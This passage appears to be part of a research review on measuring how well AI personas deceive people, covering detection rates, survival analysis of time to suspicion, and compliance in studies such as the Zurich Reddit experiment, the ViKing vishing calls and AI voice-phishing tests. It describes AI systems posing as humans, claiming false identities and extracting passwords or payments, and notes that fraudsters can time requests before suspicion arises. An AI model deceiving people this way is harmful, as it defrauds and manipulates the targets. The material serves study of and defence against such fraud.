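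A higher detection rate can make each suspicion less informative. Suppose a direct question raises the detection rate to 60% but the false-alarm rate to 30%. The ratio of the two rates falls to 2, and sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.2 to 0.8. If 10% of partners are AI, the share of suspicions that are correct falls from 53% to 18%.

In either case, a person's lack of suspicion is only weak evidence that their partner is human. With the original rates and 10% AI partners, 8,000 of the 96,200 people who voice no doubt (8.3%) are talking to a machine, a share only slightly below the 10% among all participants.

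Second opinions can help if people form them independently. Two independent suspicions at the original rates would multiply the odds by 100, so they would be right about half the time even if only 1% of partners were AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also treats accusations from several reviewers as a stronger signal than a single one. Reviewers of two gardening titles, for example, cited a non-existent author or AI-generated images. But people often see each other's opinions before giving their own. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users judge whether media is real, raises this problem about its own results. It also found that users mistook real material for AI more often over time, though the cause could be better AI, changing habits on the forum or a different mix of posts.

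### Detection by targets and by platforms

A website's operator can detect a persona that no target has suspected, because it can examine technical records and compare the behaviour of many accounts. A target usually sees only the messages and perhaps a profile. An experiment on Reddit shows how much the two kinds of detection can differ.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best, which a researcher checked for harmful content before posting it. Many of the accounts claimed personal identities, and the forum's moderators listed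 examples including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after their release and found that 43% claimed such an identity (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026).

Comments tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, politics and other traits earned deltas 18% of the time, untailored ones 17%, and human comments 3%. A third version, which the team trained on successful past comments to match the community's style, earned them 9% of the time. The team did not measure how human each version seemed, so it is unclear whether this version, the least persuasive of the three, also blended in best.

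According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. That would be an unprompted suspicion rate of zero, but it is weak evidence that nobody had doubts. In their announcement, the moderators assured users that Rule 3 of the forum did not prevent them from discussing these fake accounts, which implies that accusing another user of being an AI could normally break the rules. Users could also have reported a comment privately or ignored it. They had little evidence to judge by, since the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads and most threads contained only one. The team also did not report how often users of the forum accused real people of being AI, so there is no human rate to compare with the zero.

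Reddit did better, at least by one count. It removed 21 of the team's 34 accounts (62%), according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article from the University of Melbourne. This fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active. The moderators wrote that Reddit had removed the others for violating its terms of service, but this does not necessarily mean that it had recognised them as AI. Software that catches spam or linked accounts could remove a persona without anyone judging whether a human wrote its messages. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said that the company had been able to detect "many of these fake accounts". But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Lee also said Reddit had not known about the experiment beforehand.

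The 62% is a share of accounts, so it can't be compared with a share of targets who had doubts. An account may have posted dozens of comments before Reddit removed it, and users may have read them and changed their minds. Judging how well the removals protected users requires knowing when each took place and how many people had read the comments by then. It also requires knowing how many real people lost their accounts to the same checks, since a platform can raise its detection rate by removing more accounts.

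## Time to suspicion

*Time to suspicion* is the time from first contact until a target first doubts the persona. A detection rate doesn't show this, because if 30% of targets detect the deception, they may have done so in the first minute or after sending money.

Researchers can measure time to suspicion in minutes, days or turns (a turn is one message, or one stretch of speech), and the choice can change which persona goes unsuspected for longer. Suppose targets typically doubt persona A after 20 messages in one afternoon, and persona B after 12 messages spread over two weeks. A lasts longer in turns and B in days. Turns are better for comparing how well two models stay in character, because slow replies don't increase the count, while minutes or days are better for working out whether anyone has time to step in.

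The measured time also depends on the starting point. If a persona writes on Monday and the target replies on Thursday and becomes suspicious on Friday, the time is four days from the first message but one day from the reply. Measuring from the reply also leaves out everyone who saw through the first message and ignored it. Similarly, a study that recruits people who have already been talking to a persona for a week misses anyone who saw through it on the second day, because they will already have left the conversation.

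The end point is easiest to identify when people voice suspicion unprompted, because a message such as "are you a bot?" has a time stamp. When researchers prompt people about suspicion, they either rely on people's memories afterwards or ask repeatedly during the contact, which may cause the suspicion they are trying to time.

### The survival curve, the hazard and censoring

Many targets never become suspicious during a study, so researchers cannot record a time to suspicion for them. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this situation. Medical researchers have long used it to compare treatments by how long patients live. In a persona study, a target "survives" for as long as they remain unsuspecting.

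The *survival curve* gives the share of targets who have not yet doubted the persona at each point in time. It starts at 100% and never rises. The *hazard* is the chance that a target who is not yet suspicious becomes so in the next interval, such as a day. With a constant hazard of 10% a day, the curve falls to 90%, then 81%, then 73%. Real hazards probably vary over time. A persona with an obviously artificial voice would have a high hazard in the first minute and a lower one later. One that forgets earlier conversations might have a rising hazard, because there is more to forget each day.

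*Censoring* means that observation of a person ends before the event happens. If a target is still unsuspecting when a seven-day study ends, researchers know only that the time to suspicion is more than seven days. Dropping this person from the data would make the persona look easier to detect than it is, and recording "seven days" would wrongly count the person as having become suspicious on day seven.

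In a hypothetical study, ten targets talk to a persona for up to seven days. Three become suspicious, on days 2, 4 and 6. Two others stop replying, on days 3 and 5, without having voiced any doubt. The remaining five still suspect nothing at the end.

Researchers usually draw the curve using the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each day when somebody becomes suspicious, they take the targets who were still in contact and unsuspecting just beforehand and calculate what fraction stayed unsuspecting. They then multiply these fractions together.

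| Day | Event | In contact and unsuspecting beforehand | Fraction staying unsuspecting | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suspicion | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Dropout | 9 | – | 90% |
| 4 | Suspicion | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 5 | Dropout | 7 | – | 79% |
| 6 | Suspicion | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 7 | Study ends | 5 | – | 66% |

An estimated 66% of targets remain unsuspecting at day 7. Dropouts count only for as long as they were in contact. The estimate is very rough because there are only ten targets, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

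Other summaries of the same ten people give quite different impressions. The average time among those who became suspicious is 4 days, but this ignores the seven who didn't, and it would still be 4 days if the same three were the only ones out of a thousand. Counting the other seven as if they became suspicious on day 7 gives an average of 6.1 days. That figure depends on the length of the study. If the study had lasted 30 days and nobody else had become suspicious, the average would be 22.2 days. The median, which is the time by which half the targets have become suspicious, is not reached, because the curve never falls to 50%. Researchers can report that the median was not reached, together with the share still unsuspecting at a few fixed times.

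A benchmark that puts AI agents in the victim's place has the same difficulty when an agent never recognises the attack. The benchmark can calculate an average by entering the maximum turn for these cases, but very different personas can then get the same score. Suppose the limit is 20 turns. Half the agents recognise persona A at turn 2 and the other half never do, while every agent recognises persona B at turn 11. Both personas average 11 turns. Raising the limit to 40 would increase A's average to 21 and leave B's at 11.

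The two personas are also dangerous at different times, despite sharing an average of 11. If both ask for a password on turn 5, half of A's agents and all of B's are still unsuspecting. By turn 15, half of A's agents are still unsuspecting, but none of B's are. An average calculated this way is the mean number of turns, out of the first 20, that an agent remains unsuspecting. It isn't the average time to recognition, and readers also need to know how many agents never recognised the attack.

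### Dropouts and payments

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who drop out would have become suspicious at the same rate as those who stayed. This is often doubtful for personas, since a person who suspects they are talking to a machine may stop replying, as the Bumble match described earlier did.

Researchers can check how much this matters by calculating the result under the two extreme assumptions about dropouts. If the two dropouts among the ten targets in the invented study had silently become suspicious on the days they left, 50% of targets would have remained unsuspecting at day 7, and the median would be 6 days. If both would have stayed unsuspecting all week, the share at day 7 would be 70%. The result is therefore between 50% and 70%, before allowing for chance. The range would be much wider if half the targets had dropped out. Researchers can narrow it by asking dropouts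 why they left, though any suspicion they report would count as prompted.

Payment needs different treatment from leaving. Suppose the two people who left on days 3 and 5 had instead paid, and the persona had then disappeared with the money. Payment before suspicion is a *competing event* because it ends the encounter, so researchers can't observe when the target would otherwise have become suspicious.

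Treating the payers as dropouts would again give 66% unsuspecting and 34% suspicious. That estimates what would have happened if nobody could pay, assuming the payers were as likely to grow suspicious as everyone else, though they were probably more trusting. A more useful description of what happened is that 30% became suspicious first, 20% paid first and 50% did neither. Statisticians call these shares cumulative incidences.

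Researchers should record suspicion that arises after payment separately from earlier suspicion. A target whose online partner disappears with the money is likely to become suspicious quickly. If researchers combine the two kinds of suspicion, a persona that succeeds in defrauding people will seem easy to detect.

### Survival analysis for chatbots

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) introduced survival analysis to chatbot evaluation in *Spot The Bot*. They expected people to recognise every bot eventually, so they compared bots by how long each could pass as human.

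To avoid the cost of having people chat with each system, the researchers had bots talk to one another. They made three versions of each conversation, cut off after two, three and five exchanges, or after one, two and three where conversations were shorter. They also mixed in conversations between people. Paid readers then labelled each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure". Different readers saw each version, so nobody judged the same conversation twice.

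If a reader labels a speaker a bot after five exchanges, the giveaway could have come at any point up to then. Deriu and colleagues therefore recorded an interval from zero to five, which is known as interval censoring. A label of "human" or "unsure" meant that the bot had survived at least five exchanges. They used these records to estimate a survival curve for each bot. They had also tried letting readers mark when they became sure, but the readers' behaviour was too erratic.

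The survival curves ranked the bots in almost the same order as direct comparisons. The only exception was a pair of bots that did not differ significantly by either method. Deriu and colleagues also used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. Bots that gave sensible answers generally survived longer, but specific answers made little difference.

The readers in this study were judges who could not steer the conversations they read. The curves show how much text a suspicious reader needed, which could be far less than an unsuspecting target would need. The longest conversations had only five exchanges, too few to test whether a bot remembers what it said a week earlier. The expectation that people will eventually spot every bot has also become less credible. If some targets would never become suspicious however long they talked, the survival curve levels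 off above zero, and that level may be more informative than any average time.

### Ten seconds on a video call

Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, asked people how long it took them to realise they were talking to an AI. The researchers recorded 200 video calls, each between a paid participant and an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice. The calls averaged about 11 minutes and consisted of small talk, a mock job interview, party planning or storytelling. The researchers instructed the agents to present themselves as human and did not tell participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

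Most participants (80.5%) said they had realised within 10 seconds, and another 13% said within 30 seconds. Two people (1%) said they had never realised. On a survival curve, the share who had not yet realised falls to 19.5% after 10 seconds, 6.5% after 30 seconds and 4% after two minutes. The median reported time is under 10 seconds.

Participants gave these answers after the researchers had debriefed them and told them that the other party was an AI. The first question was how long it had taken them to realise this, "if at all". Learning the truth first can make people remember a vague unease as recognition, and some participants may not have wanted to admit that a machine had fooled them. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that movements of the mouth and face had revealed the agent "from the very beginning". The 80.5% therefore measures what people said after disclosure,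 and the share who would have said they suspected an AI ten seconds into the call could be much lower.

The study also had no comparison group that talked to a human. People who had talked to a real stranger over a poor connection, and were then told the stranger was an AI, might also have reported noticing something odd straight away. Researchers could also check the recordings for when each participant first voiced doubt.

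Still, hindsight is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents had noticeable flaws. Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement (18.0% of responses), followed by the voice (16.1%) and facial expressions (11.3%). The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation. A text persona has no face, and nobody expects an instant reply to a text message, so these times to suspicion are a poor guide to how long a text persona would go unsuspected.

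Participants rated the agents' appearance, voice and conversation on a five-point scale, and "quite realistic" was the most common answer for all three. So people can find an agent quite realistic and still say they recognised it as artificial almost at once. The agents did worst on appearance and had their largest share of "very realistic" ratings for conversation. One weak channel, such as appearance, may be enough to expose a persona even if the others are convincing.

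Researchers also can't assume that a person who keeps talking in a paid study is still unsuspecting. In this study, the instructions asked participants to stay on the line for at least ten minutes, and most did, even though they said they had recognised the AI within seconds.

### Whether longer contact exposes a persona

More time gives a persona more chances to make a mistake and the target more chances to ask a revealing question. It also gives the persona more information to use and the target more reason to trust it. Several experiments provide evidence about which effect is stronger, although all the participants knew that an AI was present.

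*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports games in which judges at a New Zealand university questioned GPT-4-Turbo and a real person side by side for as long as they liked. The judges identified the AI in 36 of 37 games (97%). The games lasted 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12. In a comparison game, judges had to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman. They took 24 minutes on average and were right 43% of the time.

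Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit in other tests is too short, and they attribute their different conclusion to removing it. Their experiment doesn't show that removing the limit made the difference, because no group of judges had a five-minute limit. They also prompted GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, which many judges associate with AI, and this could explain much of the result. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, judges picked the real person over GPT-4o with a plain prompt in 78% of games, so an older model without a good persona can do badly even when judges have only five minutes.

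In the experiment, game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. This isn't strong evidence that time makes no difference, because the judges chose when to stop. Judges who spot the machine early will finish early, while those who are struggling will carry on, which could hide any benefit of extra time. Judges also gave only one wrong answer in the games with an AI, so there was almost no variation in accuracy for game length to explain.

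Restrepo Echavarría's 2025 test had a different design, with chats of about seven minutes, and the judges identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 runs. Giunti's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) disputes the conclusion that the model fails Turing's test. Because all ten runs used the same prompt, they can't separate the effect of the chat's length from the effect of the prompt. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy is also wide, from about 60% to 98%.

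Jones and Bergen come closest to isolating the effect of duration. In their replication with 15-minute games, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games and could not stop early. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute version. All the language models used the persona prompt from the earlier test, but OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it.

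| AI partner | Win rate at 5 minutes, Prolific judges | Win rate at 15 minutes, Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 75.5% (111 of 147) | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa, persona | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

The drop from 75.5% to 59.3% could be due to the extra time, the change of model or both. A prompt that suited GPT-4.5 may not suit GPT-5 as well. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because the model, the persona and the source of judges were the same in both versions. Its win rate fell by 9 points (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2). ELIZA's fell by nearly 11 points, with similar uncertainty. Combining the two gives a drop of about 10 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 18 if all games are treated as independent. The extra ten minutes probably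 helped judges a little, but the two versions ran at different times with different people, and judges were not randomly assigned to 5 or 15 minutes.

Even after 15 minutes, judges could not reliably pick the real person over either language model. The persona prompt had a much larger effect than test length, adding 33 points to GPT-4.5's win rate among Prolific judges in the five-minute test. If a long test of one persona and a short test of another give different results, the difference is therefore likely to come from the personas.

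Game length can also be misleading in the five-minute games, because judges chose when to stop. Longer games were associated with higher accuracy against LLaMa but lower accuracy against ELIZA. Presumably, judges who recognised ELIZA immediately ended the game early, while those who were unsure kept playing. When everyone had to stay for 15 minutes, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which would be closer to a long-running fraud.

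Repeated encounters may teach people more than one long conversation. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), children at a summer camp played a chat game in which an AI double imitated each child. Groups of three children and three doubles chatted for 100 seconds at a time and then voted on whom to eliminate. At the end, the game revealed who had been an AI. Children voted for an AI 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the doubles had more personal information by then and wrote more like the children.

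A paired test of that improvement gave p = 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance. A more detailed model of 215 votes showed significant improvement on the second day and across rounds of a game. The percentages overstate how well players could spot an AI, because a player voting at random among the other five would pick one 60% of the time at the start, and children could easily recognise the double that was claiming to be them.

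The children's tactics changed more clearly. Messages that exploited something the AI could not know, such as the colour of the wall, rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total. Messages coordinating votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%. The children knew that AIs were playing, received feedback and could work together. A target in a months-long online romance usually has none of these advantages, so they may not learn from more contact with one persona what the children learned in two days of the game.

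### Suspicion that goes away

In a survival curve, a person usually counts as suspicious from their first doubt onward, even though people can change their minds. On the Indian crisis helpline discussed earlier, reassurance reduced suspicion in more than half of the suspicious clients who received it, although the counsellors there really were human.

In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024), university students spent an hour in one-to-one text debates about the best diet, trying to persuade other players and end up in the majority. In 17 of the games, three of the six players were AI personas running on GPT-4 and Llama 2. The students did not learn this until the end, so they were targets of deception about whether the other players were human, although some were already looking for bots.

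Fourteen students correctly said they suspected another player of being an AI. This happened in 9 of the 17 games, and in those nine games 13 other students did not identify any AI player. An exposed AI player could therefore go on debating people who had noticed nothing. Flamino and colleagues observed that an AI player that failed to hide its identity in one conversation did not necessarily fail in later ones. Those later conversations may have been with other people, so this doesn't clearly show that the same student became suspicious and then changed their mind.

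Some of the mistakes that exposed the AI players could only have happened after a while, such as greeting a partner again in the middle of a conversation, confusing what the two had said earlier, or breaking off abruptly after using up their allowance of messages. A partner could notice others, such as a long and formal style, almost immediately. Suspicion arose in 21 conversations between a student and an AI player. The AI's behaviour triggered it in 13 of them, and in the other 8 the student was already looking for bots. The same persona will therefore have a shorter time to suspicion among people who are already suspicious when they arrive.

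Where doubts can fade, researchers should record each change in a target's belief, including when they first doubted the persona and whether they came to trust it again, as well as what they believed when it made its request. Otherwise, a target who doubts on day 2, accepts an explanation on day 3 and pays on day 5 would count as an early detection.

### Before or after the decision point

Whether suspicion can protect a target depends on when the persona makes its request. Ho and colleagues call the time a warning or other intervention takes to reach the recipient *intervention latency*, and the time then left before the decision point *decision margin*. If detection software needs 30 seconds of speech before it can warn someone, but the caller persuades them to read out a security code after 20 seconds, the decision margin is minus 10 seconds.

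Researchers can time a target's own doubts in the same way. Suppose the persona in the invented seven-day study asks for money on day 5. Of the ten targets, one became suspicious on day 2, three days before the request, and another on day 4, one day before it. A third became suspicious on day 6, the day after the request. The detection rate is 30%, but only 20% of the targets became suspicious before the request. If the persona had asked on day 1, no target would have become suspicious early enough to refuse a payment that day.

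The most relevant value on the survival curve is therefore its height at the decision point, which was 79% on day 5. The median time to suspicion can be a poor guide. A persona that people typically see through after two days is dangerous if it asks for a password within an hour, while one that typically lasts ten days may get nothing if it waits two weeks to ask. Fraudsters choose when to ask, so they can ask earlier if people tend to see through their persona quickly.

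A positive margin still has to be long enough for the target to act on their suspicion, such as by ringing a relative or calling the company on a number they already have. A persona can use up that time by insisting on an immediate answer.

Many frauds involve more than one request for payment, so suspicion that arises after the first payment may still prevent later ones. In the fake dating service that OpenAI described, for instance, a man who became suspicious after the first payment could have avoided the larger ones that followed.

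## Target compliance: clicking, disclosing and paying

*Target compliance* means that a target does what the persona asks. Researchers usually report it as the share of targets who carry out a particular action before the study ends. They can count actions without asking targets what they believed, so the measure avoids many of the problems with questions about suspicion. But the share depends heavily on what the persona asks for, what the target has to lose and what the target knows beforehand, so it means little without those details.

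### Five actions, from cheap to costly

The usual requests are to reply, click a link, install software, disclose information and pay, roughly in order from least to most harmful to the target. Tests replace each harmful action with a harmless one.

| Action | What the test counts | What it stands in for | What ethics rules put out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | An answer to a first message | Giving a stranger time and attention | Months of emotional manipulation |
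| Click | Opening a tracked link | Reaching a page that steals passwords or spreads malware | Stealing the password or infecting the device |
| Install | Adding a harmless app | Giving an attacker access to a phone or computer | Using that access |
| Disclose | Revealing invented data | Revealing a real password or identity number | Collecting real secrets |
| Pay | Giving up part of a study bonus, or play money | Sending savings to a criminal | Keeping the target's own money |

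The order isn't strict, since giving away £1 does less harm than giving away a bank password. Conversation studies have used the install step least, though Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam trial included it.

Some studies don't include a request for the target to comply with. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard only the opening parts of scam calls, in human and synthetic voices. The researchers left out requests for personal data, money or action to avoid distressing anyone. Such a study can show whether listeners recognise a synthetic voice, but not what they would do if the caller asked for something.

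Clicks are easier to study with real recipients. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared AI-written personalised emails with emails by human experts and with ordinary scam emails from online databases. The fully automated emails had a click rate of 54%, matching the experts' emails, compared with 12% for the ordinary scam emails. The experts' emails are the more useful comparison, because the ordinary emails differed in personalisation as well as in who wrote them. A click is also an early step, and the recipient can still close the page without losing anything.

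### Agreeing and doing

A target who says "yes, I'll send it tonight" has agreed but not yet complied. In the invented campaign described earlier, 30 people agreed to pay but only 10 paid. A study that counted agreements would report three times as many successes as one that counted payments.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) distinguished between wanting to sign a petition and actually signing it. In their two experiments, AI models talked to UK adults about real petitions, and the adults then said whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and press a button. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage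 points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The researchers also measured how much each conversation changed people's opinions of the petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the model to pack its messages with information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

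The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. Hackenburg and colleagues are still right that anyone interested in actions should measure actions. Neither experiment involved a persona, but the same caution applies to studies that infer what targets would do from how convincing they say a persona was.

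### ViKing: one caller, four levels of warning

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether people would disclose information over the phone. ("Vishing" is voice phishing, or fraud by phone call.) They built ViKing, a system that phoned people and talked with them. It turned the target's speech into text, passed the text to GPT-4-Turbo and read the model's answer aloud in a synthetic voice.

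The 240 participants, recruited through Prolific, played the secretary of a fictitious company, Innovatech Solutions. They had a page of company information in front of them, some of it public and some sensitive. Each took three calls, in random order, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. The third was after a secret:

- "Michael", posing as the head of a partner company, wanted the chief executive's direct phone number.
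- "Sophia", posing as IT support, wanted the secretary's username and password.
- "Samantha", posing as a human resources officer, wanted the secretary's social security number.

Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed the secret. The researchers had divided them into four groups of 60 and given each group a stronger warning than the last. The paper's breakdown of failed calls gives the number of disclosures in each group.

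| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed (of 60) | Rate | 95% interval | Phone number (of 20) | Social security number (of 20) | Password (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 | 77% | 65% to 86% | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 58% | 46% to 70% | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 | 38% | 27% to 51% | 8 | 8 | 7 |
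| Be careful, because phone scammers have attacked the company before | 20 | 33% | 23% to 46% | 6 | 8 | 6 |

ViKing's software, personas and requests stayed the same, but compliance fell from 77% with the mildest warning to 33% with the strictest. A compliance rate therefore depends on the people called and what they have been told, as well as on the persona. If one laboratory had tested ViKing with the mildest warning and another had tested a somewhat better caller with the strictest, the better caller would probably have looked much worse.

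The groups took part one after another, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the decline. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the fall was so large (43 points, with an interval from about 27 to 59). The difference between the two strictest warnings, 23 disclosures against 20, could easily be due to chance.

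The content of the warning also seems to have mattered. A general instruction not to reveal sensitive information barely reduced disclosure of the chief executive's phone number, which 17 of 20 people still gave away. When the warning listed direct phone numbers as an example, only 8 of 20 did. Most of the drop in password disclosure came with the general warning, probably because people already knew that passwords are sensitive. Each group had 20 people, so the pattern is only suggestive.

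The study also had to decide what counts as complying. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Three gave false information, and technical faults spoiled the other four calls. Figueiredo and colleagues counted all of these as failed attacks. In a real office, a secretary who transfers the call might stop the attack or pass it on to a less careful colleague.

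### Trust, realism and disclosure in the ViKing calls

Participants rated the callers' credibility before learning that the callers were AI. Some 46% chose "mostly" or "highly" credible, 22% were neutral and 32% were less favourable. The paper's headline figure of 68% includes the neutral answers. About 42% had felt comfortable sharing information and 41% had felt uncomfortable. More people disclosed the secret than said they were comfortable. One participant who gave out the chief executive's number wrote afterwards that they were not sure it had been the right thing to do.

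After participants learned the truth, about 52% called the voice mostly or completely realistic, and 35% called it mostly or completely artificial. Most (56%) said they had suspected an AI immediately, another 26% said they had after a few exchanges, and only 4% said they never had.

That makes 197 people who said they had suspected an AI early on. Even if all 43 of the others disclosed the secret, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed it must have said they suspected an AI early. Fewer may really have done so, because they were asked after the disclosure and hindsight may have affected their answers. But if the answers are even roughly right, many people thought they were talking to a machine and gave it the secret anyway. This isn't necessarily foolish, because honest companies use automated callers too, and someone can correctly doubt that "Sophia" is human while still believing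 that she works for IT support.

People who disclosed information did rate the callers as more credible and the voices as more realistic, though the correlation with voice quality was weak, at about 0.2. It is also unclear what caused what, because participants gave the ratings after the calls, and someone who has just handed over a password may prefer to remember the caller as believable.

Call length raises a similar problem. Longer calls were less likely to succeed, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that more time gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But the researchers had instructed ViKing to end a call once it had achieved its goal. Success therefore shortened the calls, so the relationship would appear even if extra time did not help targets.

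### Invented secrets and missing volunteers

Participants in the ViKing study risked nothing by disclosing information. The password was not real, the social security number belonged to a fictional secretary, and participants earned about £12 an hour whatever they said. They had been instructed to help callers, and the information was on the screen in front of them. These conditions probably raised compliance, especially in the group told only to be professional. That group's 77% compliance rate may largely reflect how people think an obliging secretary behaves.

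Role play can also lower compliance. People who know they are in a study may look for the trick, and those in the strictest group had just watched a video about phone scams. Real employees may have had the same training months ago and be distracted when the phone rings. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that their rates don't carry over directly to real attacks. The comparison between warnings is more trustworthy than any single rate, since all four groups did the same role play with the same secrets of no real value.

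Of the 1,099 volunteers, 240 remained in the final sample. Another 781 started the study but left without submitting anything, and 20 ran out of time. The researchers rejected another 38, including 20 who let a call go to an answering machine, and excluded 20 more, nearly all because of technical problems.

Dividing the 124 disclosures by all 1,099 volunteers gives 11%, but this is a poor estimate of compliance because many of the people who left probably never received a call. Judging by the researchers' logs, some seem to have opened several studies at once to reserve a place. A more serious concern is that cautious people may have been more likely to leave. Volunteers had to provide a working phone number, and people who dislike giving their number to strangers might also be good at keeping secrets from callers. If many of them left at that point, 52% overstates what the full group would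 have done. The researchers don't know why most people left, so nobody can correct for this possible bias.

The study also had no human callers. It shows that an automated caller can obtain secrets in this game, but a human reading the same script might have obtained more or fewer.

### What people say they would do

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) included human voices and a much larger sample. Each of 4,100 US adults heard one recording or read one transcript, usually of a scam call, and then answered questions about it. The callers posed, for example, as a bank card company, a charity or a relative in trouble.

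Overall, 16.5% "complied" with the AI scams, meaning they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Nobody spoke to a caller or handed anything over. The figure therefore can't show that people are harder to fool than ViKing's 52% suggests, because the two studies count different things. Combining "yes" with "unsure" also means that a caller's compliance rate wouldn't rise if it persuaded unsure listeners to say yes.

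Compliance depended heavily on the request, as it had on the warnings in the ViKing study. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives the highest rate as 36.1%, for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. The odds of complying with that call were 5.33 times those for the card company's call, which implies a rate of about 10% for the latter. Human voices also did well with emotional stories, reaching 24.1% with a grandmother-themed police call and 32.6% with a charity appeal.

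Listeners were poor at telling which callers were AI. They correctly labelled 70.3% of the AI voices, but they also called most human voices AI, recognising them as human only 24% to 46% of the time. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.2 to 0.4, depending on the human voice. Ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than ratings of how human the caller seemed. The same person gave both ratings and answered the compliance question, so a generally trusting listener would score high on all three. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a scammer most needs a more human voice.

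### Scammers as targets

In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, AI personas emailed the known scammers described earlier over five months to learn which bank accounts they used. Criminals receive and move stolen money through these "mule" accounts. The scammers had something to lose by disclosing one, because banks can close a mule account once they know about it.

Scammers answered in 48.7% of the 2,638 conversations opened and gave away an account in 17.7%. (The paper's rate of about 32% for answered conversations, as noted earlier, doesn't match its own counts.)

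The study also reports a "human acceptance rate" of 69%, which is the share of AI-drafted messages that the system's own operators sent unchanged (1,905 of 2,760). They reviewed these drafts during the last part of the deployment, which ran for 34 days, and could edit each one before it went out. The rate shows how often the operators were satisfied with a draft. It doesn't measure whether scammers accepted the persona as human.

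Even as a measure of drafting, the 69% is doubtful. The paper also sorts the drafts by how much operators changed them, and by that breakdown only about 42% were unchanged. It also reports that operators left 51.5% of drafts unchanged in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones. The overall rate must fall between those two figures, so it could be 42% but can't be 69%.

The operators' edits made no visible difference to how often scammers disclosed an account. They did so in 17.8% of all conversations when the AI's messages went out unedited and 17.3% when operators could change them. Disclosure came sooner in the edited conversations, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, and Siadati and colleagues credit human oversight for this. But the unedited phase lasted 120 days and the edited one only 34, so a disclosure that would have taken six weeks could appear only in the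 unedited phase. The same censoring problem could account for much of the difference in speed here.

The deployment shows that AI personas can get real people to act against their own interests, at least when those people are scammers. But the 17.7% figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary people would reveal a secret. A scammer who believes the victim is real wants to send the account number, because the money cannot arrive without it, whereas an ordinary target has no such reason to provide a password.

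Some of the scammers' fastest replies were probably automatic. About 12% of their replies came within a minute, but only 1.3% came between one and five minutes, a gap that human typing speeds would not normally produce. An automatic reply still counts towards the 48.7%, even if no person read the persona's message.

### How often people pay, and how much

The average amount a persona obtains per target is the share of targets who pay multiplied by the average payment among those who do. A persona that asks for very little may persuade a large share of targets to pay but still obtain a low average amount per target.

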